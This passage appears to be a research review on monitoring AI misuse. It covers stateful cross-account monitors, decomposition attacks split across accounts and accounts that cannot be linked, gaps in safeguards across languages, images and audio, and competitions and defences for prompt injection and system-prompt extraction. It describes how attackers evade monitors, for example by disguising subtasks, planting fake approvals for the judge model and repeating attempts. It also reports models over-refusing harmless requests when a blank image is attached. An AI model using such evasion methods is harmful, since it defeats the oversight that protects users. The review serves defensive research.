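In another study from June 2025, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues presented a lightweight sequential monitor that works on one conversation at a time. It rereads the conversation as it grows and judges whether the requests so far add up to something harmful. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) describe the study's dataset, DecomposedHarm, in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. The part covering AI agents has 582 harmful tasks, each split into three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless sequences for comparison.

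Pramod and colleagues turned the lists of requests into full transcripts by having an open model, Gemma 4, write the agent's replies and simulate its tools. They then compared monitors at a false-positive rate of at most 10%. A monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78.4% of the harmful transcripts, and one that read the whole conversation caught 95.6%. This agrees with the original study's finding that monitors work better on whole conversations than on single messages. Stopping one harmless conversation in ten would hardly be practical for a live service, so a provider should expect lower recall than these figures.

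The benchmark also measures whether monitors flag harm within a window that Pramod and colleagues define as running from the agent's first harmful commitment to the step that carries out the attacker's goal. The whole-conversation monitor raised its first flag inside that window in only 16.6% of harmful transcripts, and the best design did so in 49.5%. Nearly all the other first flags came before the window, many of them on the user's message just before the agent committed itself. An early flag leaves time to stop the attack, but a monitor that flags harmless preparation will also stop people whose preparation never leads to harm. The timing figures are approximate because AI models labelled the start of each window, and two of them picked the same message in 67.5% of the cases that both checked.

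Pramod and colleagues also wrote versions in which the agent refused the first harmful step. On most models, monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these versions. The benchmark counts such flags as errors because no harm follows. A provider looking for a campaign might want to keep these flags, since a refused harmful request is evidence about the account that sent it.

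The sequential design is also specialised for harmful instructions in the user's messages. Its AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.52 when the instruction arrived in a tool's output instead. It also keeps no memory between conversations. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TwinGate* that an attacker who spreads the parts of a task over several sessions or identities resets the monitor each time.

### Linking accounts by content

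In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown and colleagues studied tasks whose parts each reach the provider through a different account. They were motivated by an espionage campaign that Anthropic had reconstructed from separate sessions. They first built a test attack in which a weak model coordinates stronger agents that never see the full goal.

The tasks were ten hard capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to recover a hidden string from a system or file prepared for the purpose. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b solved none of them alone. It solved 36.7% when it coordinated agents running on GPT-5.2 and disguised their work as ordinary engineering, and 40% without the disguise, so concealment reduced its success only slightly. GLM-5, a stronger model, solved 90% of the exercises both alone and through disguised agents, so the agents gave it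 no uplift. Split-task attacks on a guarded model are therefore most useful to people whose own models are weak. The danger from these attacks shrinks as freely available models improve, because attackers no longer need the guarded model.

At modest false-positive rates, a single-context monitor caught nearly every attack that split the task within one conversation. It caught only about 20% of those spread across accounts. To close this gap, the researchers built a monitor that handles each new request as follows:

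1. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the request with its context and scores it for suspicion from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the same text into a list of numbers, such that texts with similar content get similar lists.
3. The system compares this list with the centre of every existing cluster of earlier requests, from all accounts. The request joins the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
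4. The cluster stores the text and its score, and drops copies of text it already holds.
5. If the request is suspicious enough on its own, or the cluster has gathered enough evidence from several sessions, a second language model reads the request together with the cluster's most suspicious entries. It then allows or refuses the request. All other requests go ahead without this review.

The second trigger is the one that matters for split tasks. It adds up a cluster's k highest scores and compares the sum with a threshold, and it also requires k entries above a minimum score. Take k = 3, a threshold of 1.5 and a minimum of 0.4 (the numbers are invented), and suppose that five accounts send related requests:

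| Account | Score | Sum of the cluster's top three | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.45 | No |
| B | 0.10 | 0.55 | No |
| C | 0.55 | 1.10 | No |
| D | 0.20 | 1.20 | No |
| E | 0.60 | 1.60 | Yes |

A single-context monitor that refuses at 0.8 would let all five requests through. The request from account E brings the sum of the top three scores to 1.60, and the second model reads the requests from A, C and E together. The low scores from B and D don't reduce this sum, whereas they would pull an average over the cluster down to 0.38.

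A topic's popularity alone does not trigger a review. If fifty requests about a common programming library each score 0.3, the top three add up to only 0.9 and none is above the minimum. But three security consultants who score 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6 for similar work would trigger a review, and the second model would then have to recognise that they are doing their jobs. Its instructions are to give more weight to matching evidence from different sessions than to repetition within one session, and not to refuse merely because a text mentions vulnerabilities.

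### The cost of checking every request

A live monitor has to do all this before the user loses patience. Brown and colleagues give the cost of one request as

T = O(1) + O(dM + M log M) + qC

O(1) is the fixed amount of computation needed for the first score. The middle term is the computation needed to find the right cluster, where d is the length of each embedding and M is the number of clusters. The system multiplies the new embedding by each of the M cluster centres, number by number, and sorts the results. In the last term, C is the computation needed for the cross-context review, and q is 1 if the request goes to review and 0 otherwise.

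The clusters make the monitor usable in real time. With embeddings of 1,000 numbers and 500 clusters, comparing the request with the clusters takes 500,000 multiplications, and the sorting adds only a few thousand operations. Comparing the request with 100,000 earlier transcripts would take 100 million multiplications. Regrouping all those transcripts from scratch would take on the order of ten trillion, and the system would have to repeat this for each new request.

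The review is slow, but few requests reach it. If a review takes two seconds and one request in a hundred is reviewed, the average delay rises by only 0.02 seconds, although each reviewed request waits the full two seconds. Measured delays for about 99% of requests stayed close to those of the standard monitor, and nearly all the extra waiting fell on the remaining 1%.

### Results in simulated traffic

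For the main test, Brown and colleagues hid the attacks in records of ordinary coding agents and web chats, with either 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones. They used 50 attack tasks and repeated each test five times with fresh harmless traffic. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, so the comparison isolates the effect of memory.

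| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 times | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Stateful, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 times | Standard, set for the same recall | 85.0% | 9.01% |

Memory improved detection at both traffic levels. In the heavier traffic, the stateful monitor reached 85% recall with less than half the false alarms of the standard one. On the paper's main measure of time to detection in that traffic, the number of harmful steps before a campaign was caught fell by nearly a third, from 37.2 to 25.4. The monitor that took 37.2 steps had a recall of 68.3%, so the stateful one also caught more campaigns. In a cyberattack, the extra steps can allow an attacker who has gained access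 to a system to damage it.

Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The recall figures in the table do not show this directly, because the settings have different false-positive rates. With more harmless traffic, keeping the stateful monitor's recall around 85% meant a false-positive rate of 4.30% instead of roughly 3%. This is probably because each cluster then contains more harmless but moderately suspicious requests, which can displace the attacker's requests from the top scores.

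Even the lower false-positive rates are too high for a large service. Brown and colleagues give the example of 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor refuses something in about 400 harmless conversations, and at 4.30%, in about 1,170. Real attacks are probably far rarer than one conversation in a hundred, so the system as tested could flag conversations for closer review but is not accurate enough to ban accounts by itself.

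Other features of the test could move the results in either direction. GPT-4.1 mini is a small model, and the 2025 experiments found that a larger judge gains more from seeing a user's history. A stronger model might therefore widen the stateful monitor's lead, or it might improve the standard monitor enough to shrink it. The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises, which the test policy prohibited only as a stand-in for real attacks. Each exercise has one well-defined answer, whereas a real intrusion can last weeks and change direction. Counting one refusal as a catch also favours the monitors, because an attacker whose request fails can send another.

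### Two months of red-teaming

Six people attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, making more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They could see the suspicion scores and the cluster assigned to each request, and could reset the monitor's memory at will. Real attackers have none of these advantages, so the exercise was a hard test of the design. However, a small group with shared habits may have missed approaches that others would find.

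It exposed two failures. First, surface changes to names and vocabulary could cause the embedding model to scatter one attack over several neighbouring clusters, so that no cluster gathered enough evidence and the review came late. The researchers fixed this by having the monitor match each request to a set of related clusters instead of just one. Second, ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory too long and kept setting off alarms, which hurt harmless users. The repaired version removes duplicates, ranks the stored requests by suspicion, and passes only the top few to the second model. The paper does not compare recall on the same attacks before and after these repairs, so it is hard to say how much they helped.

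Some red-teamers attacked the second model, which has to read text that attackers wrote. They planted fake approvals and fake classifier results in that text to get the model to allow a request. Any monitor that passes suspicious text to a language model shares this weakness. The defence caught 528 of the 644 sessions that used this attack (82%). It also caught all 29 sessions in which an attacker split a task within a single conversation.

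The exercise also showed how the monitor catches ordinary jailbreaks, though it was not designed to. Variants of one jailbreak may each look only moderately suspicious, but they are similar enough to land in the same cluster, where the suspicion adds up. The monitor flagged a growing share of harmful requests as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, that share rose over roughly the first 8,000 tokens and then levelled off.

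Unlinked accounts therefore don't always give an attacker independent chances to succeed before being banned. If the accounts reuse material, each failed attempt makes the next one easier to detect, even though the provider doesn't know that they share an owner. The attacker can avoid this by starting afresh each time, but then loses the benefit of what they learned from earlier attempts.

### Attackers who change accounts

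In a 2025 study, Brown and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can escape a per-user monitor by changing accounts, but argue that each change adds work or risk. Each account may need its own payment method or verification, and opening and switching accounts can itself look unusual. They suggest that providers could make switching harder still with identity checks like those banks use.

The objection applies only partly to the 2026 monitor, which gathers evidence by content. The monitor can refuse a request, but the attacker's other accounts stay open. To close them, the provider would have to distinguish the attacker's accounts in the cluster from those of people who happened to ask about the same subject. Brown and colleagues also say that an attacker who puts enough effort into disguising the parts can still hide the evidence.

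*TwinGate*, from April 2026, goes further and assumes that the provider has no usable account data. The main difficulty is that two parts of one harmful plan may have no subject in common, so ordinary embeddings place them far apart. Sun and colleagues therefore trained an encoder on thousands of split tasks to place parts with the same harmful aim close together. A second encoder, without this training, checks that the match is more than a shared topic, so that harmless users do not come under suspicion just for sharing an interest. In tests on harmful aims that were not in the training data, TwinGate caught more than 76% with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. The false-positive rate is several times lower than in the 2026 study by Brown and colleagues, but the two tests used different attacks and different harmless traffic, so they do not show which design is better.

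The choice of harmless traffic may matter more than the choice of monitor. An ordinary developer's coding question is easy to distinguish from an attack, but a security engineer's request for exactly the function an attacker needs may be impossible to distinguish from one. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, reports false alarms on such difficult harmless traffic separately, and an August 2026 paper bases its whole argument on such requests.

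*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two situations in which three accounts each request a different piece of a harmful program. In one, a single attacker receives all three answers and combines them. In the other, the accounts belong to three strangers. The provider sees the same requests, times and account details in both situations, so no monitor that relies only on this information can tell them apart.

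The monitor can then stop the attack only by blocking a piece that the attacker needs, along with harmless requests for the same thing. For an attacker who gets one attempt per piece, and harmless requests that look no different from the attacker's, Sun and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable success rate is

1 − B/D

B is the number of harmless requests that the monitor is allowed to block. D is the number it would have to block to stop every task, if it stopped each one at the piece that requires blocking the fewest harmless requests. In one test set, 91 tasks are split into 365 pieces, and each piece matches a different harmless request. Stopping every task means blocking 91 of the 365 harmless requests, or 25%. If a provider were willing to block only 1%, 96% of attacks would still succeed.

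The monitor works better when harmless requests come from recognisable customers, such as a company that asks for the same function every week, because it can then be strict with newcomers. In the most favourable arrangement, it stopped every single-attempt attack while also stopping about 0.8% of the matching harmless requests. But attack success rose to 37% with two attempts and to 92% with sixteen.

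Sun and colleagues also tested working monitors on their 91 tasks and 11,393 matching harmless requests. A monitor could block at most 1% of the harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The best monitor within both limits still let 97.6% of single-attempt attacks succeed on the main test set. A version of Brown and colleagues' clustering monitor stopped no attacks, but this is weak evidence about the original because the retest used a much smaller judge and cut each request off at 400 characters. The harmless requests were also artificial, and nobody knows how often real users ask for exactly the pieces an attacker needs. If such users are rare, the clustering monitor could work better than the theorem suggests.

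Sun and colleagues gave an idealised monitor perfect information about which piece each request supplied. When it kept a single record for all users, it stopped every attack but blocked 22% of the matching harmless requests. When it kept a separate record for each account, attackers with fresh accounts succeeded every time. Another monitor was also given the recipient of each answer, and it stopped every attack without blocking any harmless requests. So a provider in this position gains more from better evidence about who is behind requests than from reading the requests more accurately.

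Sun and colleagues list several ways to get that evidence or manage without it. Providers can verify identities, make new accounts costly, limit the number of attempts, or release sensitive capabilities only to users with specific authorisation. Each measure also burdens honest customers, especially new ones, who have no history to show.

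## Experiments across languages, images and audio

The split-task experiments vary who sends each part of a request. Others keep the request the same and change its language or medium to test whether the safeguard still refuses it. If it doesn't, an attacker can use that language or medium to get past the safeguard, and the provider's average refusal rate may not reveal the weakness.

Uneven training data is one likely cause. English makes up 43.42% of Common Crawl, a web archive that developers widely use for training, while Tamil makes up 0.047% and Welsh 0.012%, according to *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025). A model may learn enough Tamil to answer questions but see hardly any refusals in Tamil. Classifiers have the same problem. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) lists eight supported languages for Llama Guard 3, 17 for PolyGuard and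 29 for DuoGuard.

Unlike text, images and sound first pass through an encoder, a separate network that turns them into numbers the language model can process. Refusal training done mostly on text may not carry over to requests that arrive this way.

### The same request in thirteen forms

Broomfield and colleagues tested this concern using pairs of inputs with the same meaning. They counted a system as safe across a pair if a safe response to one input guaranteed a safe response to the other. They had language models write 500 harmful instructions and made 13 versions of each, for a total of 6,500 items. The versions presented the instruction in English, Welsh or Tamil, either as plain text, in one image or across several images. Some additional versions disguised the instruction in English.

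The table gives the share of undisguised English attacks that succeeded. An automated grader counted any engagement with the harmful request as a success, so the figures include weak answers.

| Model | Text | One image | Several images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 3% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 72% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 23% | 26% |

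A model's score on text poorly predicted its score on images. Gemini 1.5 Flash resisted nearly all the text attacks but failed on most of the single images, while GPT-4o mini did slightly better on images than on text.

Attacks using Welsh and Tamil images succeeded less often than those using English ones (8.58% against 22.35%), mostly because the models failed to understand the instructions rather than because their safeguards were better. The models properly understood only 2.83% of Welsh and Tamil instructions in images, compared with 44.82% of those in text. This protection could disappear as models learn to read more languages. The 8.58% figure also depends heavily on a single result, 86% for Welsh in one image on GPT-4o, which accounts for about two-fifths of it. The standard errors imply that each Welsh or Tamil result is based on only about fifty prompts.

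The paper's proposed defence, the Structure Rewriting Guardrail, converts every input into the form that safety training covers best:

1. A model rewrites the text and images as one plain English instruction, without answering it.
2. The main model responds to the rewritten instruction.
3. If it refuses, the user receives the refusal.
4. If it doesn't, the main model answers the original input.

The guardrail cut the success rate of the two most effective kinds of image attack on GPT-4o from 44% to 6%, but raised the share of harmless requests refused from 13% to 17%. NeMo Guardrails, a widely used alternative, let through 7% of attacks but blocked 42% of harmless requests.

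The guardrail refuses if the model refuses either version, so it can add refusals but cannot remove mistaken ones. It also depends heavily on the rewriting, because if the rewriter drops the harmful part, the model approves a harmless instruction and then answers the harmful original. Broomfield and colleagues therefore recommend a rewriter at least as capable as the main model. They tested the guardrail only on English image attacks and on harmless requests made from 90 instructions, so its performance in other languages is unknown.

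### Gaps between languages

*SEALGuard* (2025) cites an early study in which GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to translated requests in 79% of the cases tested. Later tests found much smaller gaps between languages, and in some of them translated requests got fewer unsafe answers than the originals.

AI safety institutes and other government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK ran a joint test in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, anonymised as A and B. The English set had 699 prompts, and the institutes produced more than 6,000 translations, though some languages received only part of the set. A language model graded the answers, people at the institutes reviewed its grades,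 and the human grade counted when the two differed.

On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Every language scored within about 10–15% of English. The gaps were larger for jailbreaks, where Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili each fell to about 50% on at least one model. On privacy, however, English scored about 8% below the best other language on Model A and 14% below on Model B. An acceptable answer had to be relevant as well as safe, so some failures may be due to a model's poor grasp of the language rather than a gap in its safeguards.

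Zhang, Patel and colleagues ran a much larger test for *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026). They sent 315 harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models, ten times each, and collected 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses. On a sample of 300, it agreed with two human graders on 93–97% of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts.

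Failure rates ranged from 2.3% to 28.1% across the 61 configurations. Twenty-two of them, including all the Grok and DeepSeek configurations, failed most often in English. Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. A check found incomprehension in only 2.2% of the responses it covered, which suggests that the gap was not mainly due to Grok misunderstanding Bengali. GPT models more often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as expected. Providers therefore can't assume that their models fail most often in rare languages.

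To separate the possible causes, the researchers borrowed a model from educational testing, which treats each AI model as a student and each prompt as an exam question:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is the model's general ability to respond safely, and δ adjusts it for the language. The term β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the difficulty the language adds to every prompt, and τ is the difficulty it adds to this prompt alone. The factor α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

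Suppose α is 1, θ is 3, β is 1 and δ is 0. In English, where γ and τ are zero by definition, the chance of a safe response is σ(2), or 88%. In a second language with a γ of 0.2, it is 86% for prompts with a τ of 0 and 57% for a prompt with a τ of 1.5. If one prompt in twenty has the higher τ and the rest have a τ of 0, the average is less than 4 points below the English figure. An attacker who needs an answer to only that one prompt faces a much weaker safeguard than the average for the language.

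Large values of τ were most common in Javanese and Swahili, and clustered in prompts about weapons and physical crimes such as theft. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation, but a few bad translations caused extreme values. One turned hot-wiring a car into warming it up. Some test results in other languages may therefore reflect mistranslated prompts.

Models also gave less consistent answers in lower-resource languages, refusing a prompt on some runs and answering it on others. A campaign can exploit this by repeating its attempts. If a model has a 5% chance of answering a prompt it should refuse, twenty independent attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success. Repetition would not help if the model always answered the same 5% of these prompts and always refused the rest. The institutes obtained most of their results from one run per prompt, which cannot distinguish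 between these two cases.

### Images

An image can make a model either more or less cautious. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached a blank white picture to requests without changing the text. The picture was irrelevant to the requests, so any consistent change in the answers came from attaching it.

| Model | Refusals of harmless but sensitive requests, text only | With a blank image |
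|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 13% |

The requests, such as ordinary questions about privacy or self-harm, sounded harmful but were not. The image barely affected neutral requests on three of the four models. These figures come from 100 prompts on only two topics, but the effect was larger in a repeat with 300 prompts across ten topics. On harmful requests, the image lowered the attack success rate by 5 to 18 points, so some of the extra caution was useful, but it also affected people with legitimate questions. Telling the model to ignore the image removed only a small part of the effect.

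The effect also appeared in one open-weight model that the researchers ran themselves without an outside filter, so at least in that case it came from the model's own training. Three other open-weight models did not show it. A refusal rate measured on text alone may therefore be too high or too low once users attach images.

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) varied both the text and the image on ten open vision-language models, and found that refusal depended mainly on the text. When asked a neutral question about an image, the models refused 61–100% of the time if the image showed harmful text and 10–93% of the time if it was a natural harmful image. The paper attributes this difference to models treating words they read in a picture much like typed words. A scene without words has no such link to the model's text training. It would also get past a provider that checks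 images only by extracting their text for a text classifier.

### Speech and other sound

A 2025 survey, *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models*, reported that audio models often accepted spoken requests that they refused in writing. Newer results vary by model and type of request.

In *RedVox*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to record unsafe and stereotyping requests in English, French, Italian, Spanish and German. Each request came in three forms: text alone, text with silence or background noise, and speech followed by a short written question. Eight models answered 3,414 entries. The team used GPT-5.5 to grade the answers after comparing its grades with human grades on 250 of them.

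Across the models, 5.1% of answers were unsafe in English and 10.0% in the other languages. The open model Voxtral had the widest gap, from about 13% in English to 28% in Spanish and French. Speech produced the worst results overall, with 10% to 44% of answers unsafe or borderline, depending on the model. Even silence or noise raised the rate on most of the open models, by up to 20 points on Voxtral. The three proprietary models gave unsafe answers at most 3.1% of the time, but some of their answers were harmless only because the model had misunderstood the request. This was true of 9.9% of answers from GPT-realtime-2, the safest model.

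*VoxSafeBench* (2026) found less difference between text and audio in English and Chinese. Refusal of explicitly harmful requests stayed high when the requests were given as audio instead of text, and rose for Gemini models. This is compatible with the *RedVox* results, since *RedVox* found its largest gaps in open models and included many stereotypes, which models are less likely to refuse outright. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) also found no consistent effect of switching to audio. Phi-4's answers were more toxic when the request came as audio, while Qwen2's were more toxic when it came as text.

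*VoxSafeBench* includes requests that are dangerous only because of a cue in the sound, such as who is speaking or what is happening in the background. A reference model responded safely on almost every item when the cue was written into the transcript, but models that had to detect it in the audio did much worse. An ordinary transcript leaves out the cue, so a text classifier that reads only the transcript would miss it.

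Savoldi and colleagues examined the documentation of 38 speech models and found safety evaluations for only 11, nearly all in English.

### What the defences cost

The table compares five responses to these gaps. The error figures come from different tests, so they don't rank the defences.

| Defence | Errors | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the input as plain English | 6% of attacks succeed and 17% of harmless requests meet a refusal, on English image attacks | A rewrite and a trial answer before the real answer |
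| Translate, then classify | About 30% of verdicts wrong across 132 languages | Language detection and translation before the classifier |
| Train a multilingual classifier | Varies by language; scores usually highest in English | One pass through a classifier, which can be small |
| Judge the answer | Machine and human graders disagree on up to 18.9% of answers in one language | Can run while the model writes |
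| Report the worst channel | Small samples exaggerate the worst result | None for users |

Translating text into English first lets a provider keep a single English classifier, but any translation errors carry over to the classifier's input. *X-Guard* (2025) detects the language, translates the text and then classifies it. It was right on 70.38% of 65,000 samples, which is far too inaccurate for automatic blocking when attacks are rare. None of the studies of translation or rewriting reports the delay in seconds, but both methods add at least one model call to every request.

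**Multilingual training.** A classifier that reads the original language avoids the translation step, but its accuracy depends on its training data. When *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open classifier for 46 languages, was trained only on English, it missed far more harmful requests once they were translated. The developers then translated the harmful training examples but not the harmless ones, and the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of danger. It rated harmless sentences, such as the Chinese for "the weather is nice today", as almost certainly unsafe.

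The developers solved this by translating each harmful example together with a similar harmless one, so that language no longer predicted the label. But too many translated harmless examples reduced the classifier's recall in English, so they had to cap the number of these examples. Quality checks were also unreliable in languages that the checking models handled poorly. In a trial with Amharic, the checker rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including a manual review, had found accurate, so the developers switched it off for Amharic and some other African languages.

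*CultureGuard* (2025) checks its training data by translating each example back into English and comparing the safety labels, which requires no model that understands the other language. But a mistranslation passes if its label stays the same. *CREST* needs less data because it trains on 13 languages and uses their similarity to other languages to cover 100. For languages other than English, Bansal and Mishra tested it on machine-translated benchmarks, which may be easier to classify than the slang and mixed spelling of real users.

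A good English score is weak evidence that any of these systems works well in other languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) tested classifiers on African languages and found that every family of models scored highest in English, a result it calls a "deceptive ceiling". One reached 98.56 out of 100 in English on a measure that combines recall with the accuracy of its flags.

An output classifier can ignore the language and medium of the request, but it must understand the language of the answer. In the institutes' exercise, the machine grader, which judged answers after the fact, disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. It erred most often when an answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content anyway. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that automated scorers again disagreed with human reviewers in the institutes'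 later exercise on AI agents, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), most of all on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found closer agreement with GPT-5.2, which suggests that stronger graders help, but a provider would have to run such a model on every answer.

Because attackers can choose which language and medium to use, a provider should publish its worst result as well as its average. The worst result shows where other defences need work, though publishing it doesn't block attacks by itself. The main drawback is the amount of testing, which grows with every combination of language and medium. Small samples can also be misleading. If ten languages all have a true failure rate of 5% and a tester tries 100 prompts in each, there is about an even chance that at least one language will show a failure rate of 9% or more. The tester should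 therefore repeat the worst result with new prompts before treating it as a real gap.

### Several languages and media at once

Three of these studies vary both language and medium. Broomfield and colleagues put Welsh and Tamil text into images, Savoldi and colleagues recorded speech in five languages, and *VoxSafeBench* compared text with audio in English and Chinese. All three report results for each language separately, not for languages used together. Every spoken request in *RedVox* also came with a written question, so the study has no results for speech alone. Zhang, Patel and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompts mixing several languages weakened refusals.

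None of these studies tests a campaign that spreads related requests over several languages and media. They send each prompt separately and grade each answer on its own, so they can show which languages or media have weak safeguards, but not whether a monitor would connect related requests sent through several of them.

Stateful monitors that link accounts by content may fail to connect requests in different languages, because they need related requests to have similar embeddings. Bansal and Mishra took the same set of prompts in 100 languages, averaged the embeddings for each language, and found that the languages fell into eight groups. The embeddings evidently reflected language as well as meaning. A monitor built on such an encoder might put an attacker's English and Tamil requests in different clusters, so that neither cluster contains enough evidence to trigger a review. Translating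 everything into English before clustering might prevent this, though translation would add errors and delay.

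## Experiments on instructions hidden in tool outputs and documents

In the experiments described so far, the person who sent the request wanted the prohibited result. An indirect prompt injection comes from a third party, and the user is usually the victim. These attacks usually target an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools.

The attack is possible because a language model receives trusted commands and untrusted data as one stream of text, and has to infer from the text itself which parts to follow. Conventional software keeps the two apart, as *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* points out.

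Each tool connected to an agent gives attackers another channel for hidden instructions. If an agent can read email, web pages and a shared drive, anyone who can send a message, publish a page or edit a file can reach it. The attacker needs no account with the provider, so account enforcement does little to stop them, and banning the user's account would punish the victim. The attacker gets less feedback than someone attempting a jailbreak, because the agent's answers go to the user, but they can practise on their own agent.

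### Results from public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. Indirect injections succeeded far more often than direct ones, averaging 29.8% against 7.8% for breaches of confidentiality and 15.9% against 4.8% for prohibited content. All four averages are higher than the overall 3.4%, so they evidently count attempts differently. In a further test with a set of the competition's attacks, a single attempt produced 20% to 60% of the targeted violations, depending on the model, and ten attempts produced nearly all of them on most models.

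*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition limited to indirect injection. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants asked for a verdict on only a quarter of their attempts, and 12.8% of those succeeded. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent's final answer also hid the harmful action from the user.

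Successes on each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts. The participants as a group therefore fit a constant chance of success per attempt, as in the simple race between success and a ban. If that chance is 0.5%, a hundred independent attempts have about a 39% chance of at least one success. But the conditions favoured the attackers, who could read the conversation in advance and knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

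*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the same kind of test on newer models, up to August 2026. It also lists a three-week bounty for injections that work on agents in the form companies deploy.

### Nine defences against a persistent attacker

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tests how long common defences last. The attacker was the user, so the study covers direct injection, but developers use most of the same defences against indirect injection.

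The target was a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions) contained three secrets, including an authentication token. A second model wrote ten attacks per round and used the chatbot's replies to write the next ten. Each reply received a leak score: 0.30 for every secret it contained, 0.10 for the chatbot's name and 0.05 for each copied phrase of seven or more words. Any score above zero counted as a leak. The researchers switched off Gemini's own safety filters so that the results would reflect only the added defences.

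One of the nine configurations had no defence and broke almost at once. Another combined every defence except the output filter. The table shows the other seven.

| Defence | Rounds until a score of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Input filter (fixed patterns and a language model) | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Priority levels for instructions | 247 |
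| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | Not reached in 500 |
| All of these together | Not reached in 500 |

The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. Filtering outputs is easier than filtering inputs because the operator knows the secrets in advance but can't list every way of asking for them. An attacker's text also can't change how the code compares two strings, whereas the rules, markers and priority levels work only if the model follows them.

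Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the configurations with an output filter, though the six runs of 5,000 they describe would make 30,000. This result is weaker than it looks, because the filter blocked nearly the same strings that the researchers counted as leaks. They acknowledge that a reworded or encoded secret would have passed the filter and not been counted as a leak. They didn't measure how many harmless replies the filter blocked. The study comes largely from Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing.

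An output filter of this type would do little to stop an agent from following an injected instruction to delete a file, because the harm is in the action and the agent may write nothing suspicious. The closest equivalent is a rule in code that checks the action itself, such as one that allows payments only to recipients the user has already saved.

Combining defences reduced the leaks. Without the output filter, the remaining defences together still leaked information in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but the highest leak score was 0.10. Leaking one complete secret would have scored 0.30, so no complete secret got out. Each of these defences had eventually reached a score of 0.9 when used alone.

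The defence with security rules at both ends of the prompt looked safer in a short test than it proved in a longer one. At ten attacks per round, it leaked once in 250 attacks over 25 rounds (0.4%) and about 105 times in 2,770 attacks over 277 rounds (3.8%), while its worst score rose from 0.05 to 0.95. If the rate had been 3.8% from the start, the chance of at most one leak in 250 independent attacks would have been less than one in a thousand. The attacker evidently improved with practice, whereas the success rate of the competitors as a group had stayed roughly constant.

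In each campaign that broke a defence, scores stayed near zero for a long time and then, with little warning, jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round. Deep and colleagues caution against tests shorter than 50 to 100 rounds, but two of the five defences that broke lasted more than 240, so even 100 rounds would have been too few to break them.

The researchers also attacked three models with default safety settings and no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all three secrets within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst score. Each model wrote the attacks on itself, so Claude's better result could partly reflect a weaker attacker.

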